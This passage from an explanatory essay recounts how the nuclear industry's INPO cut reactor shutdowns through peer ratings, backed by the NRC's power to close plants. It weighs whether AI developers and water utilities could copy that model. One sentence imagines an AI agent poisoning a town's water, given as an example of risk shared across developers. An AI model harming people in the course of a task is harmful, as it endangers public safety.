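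Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the federal regulator, the NRC, also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that INPO's inspections and the NRC had both missed.

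In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, Joseph Rees attributes the industry's cooperation to the risk that another serious accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. Each company therefore had a strong interest in how the others behaved. INPO helped them act on that interest by announcing its plant ratings to the assembled chief executives, which embarrassed those with poor plants. The industry's own insurer also took the ratings into account when it set premiums.

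Peer pressure still needed a regulator behind it, because the threat of losing permission to operate made INPO's advice hard to ignore. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and the two most senior executives left in 1988.

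AI developers share some of this dependence on one another. An AI agent that poisoned a town's water would hurt sales for all of them, and six companies are few enough to inspect one another. But a foreign developer of open-weight models can stay out of any American scheme, while every reactor operator joined INPO. INPO was also effective partly because a careless operator could lose its licence. The June order creates no such licence for AI developers, and this is the only condition of INPO's success that the companies cannot supply themselves.

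Copying INPO among operators would be harder still. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, far too many for expert teams to visit every two years. A similar body for water could start with the largest utilities and the few suppliers whose AI agents many small utilities are likely to share.
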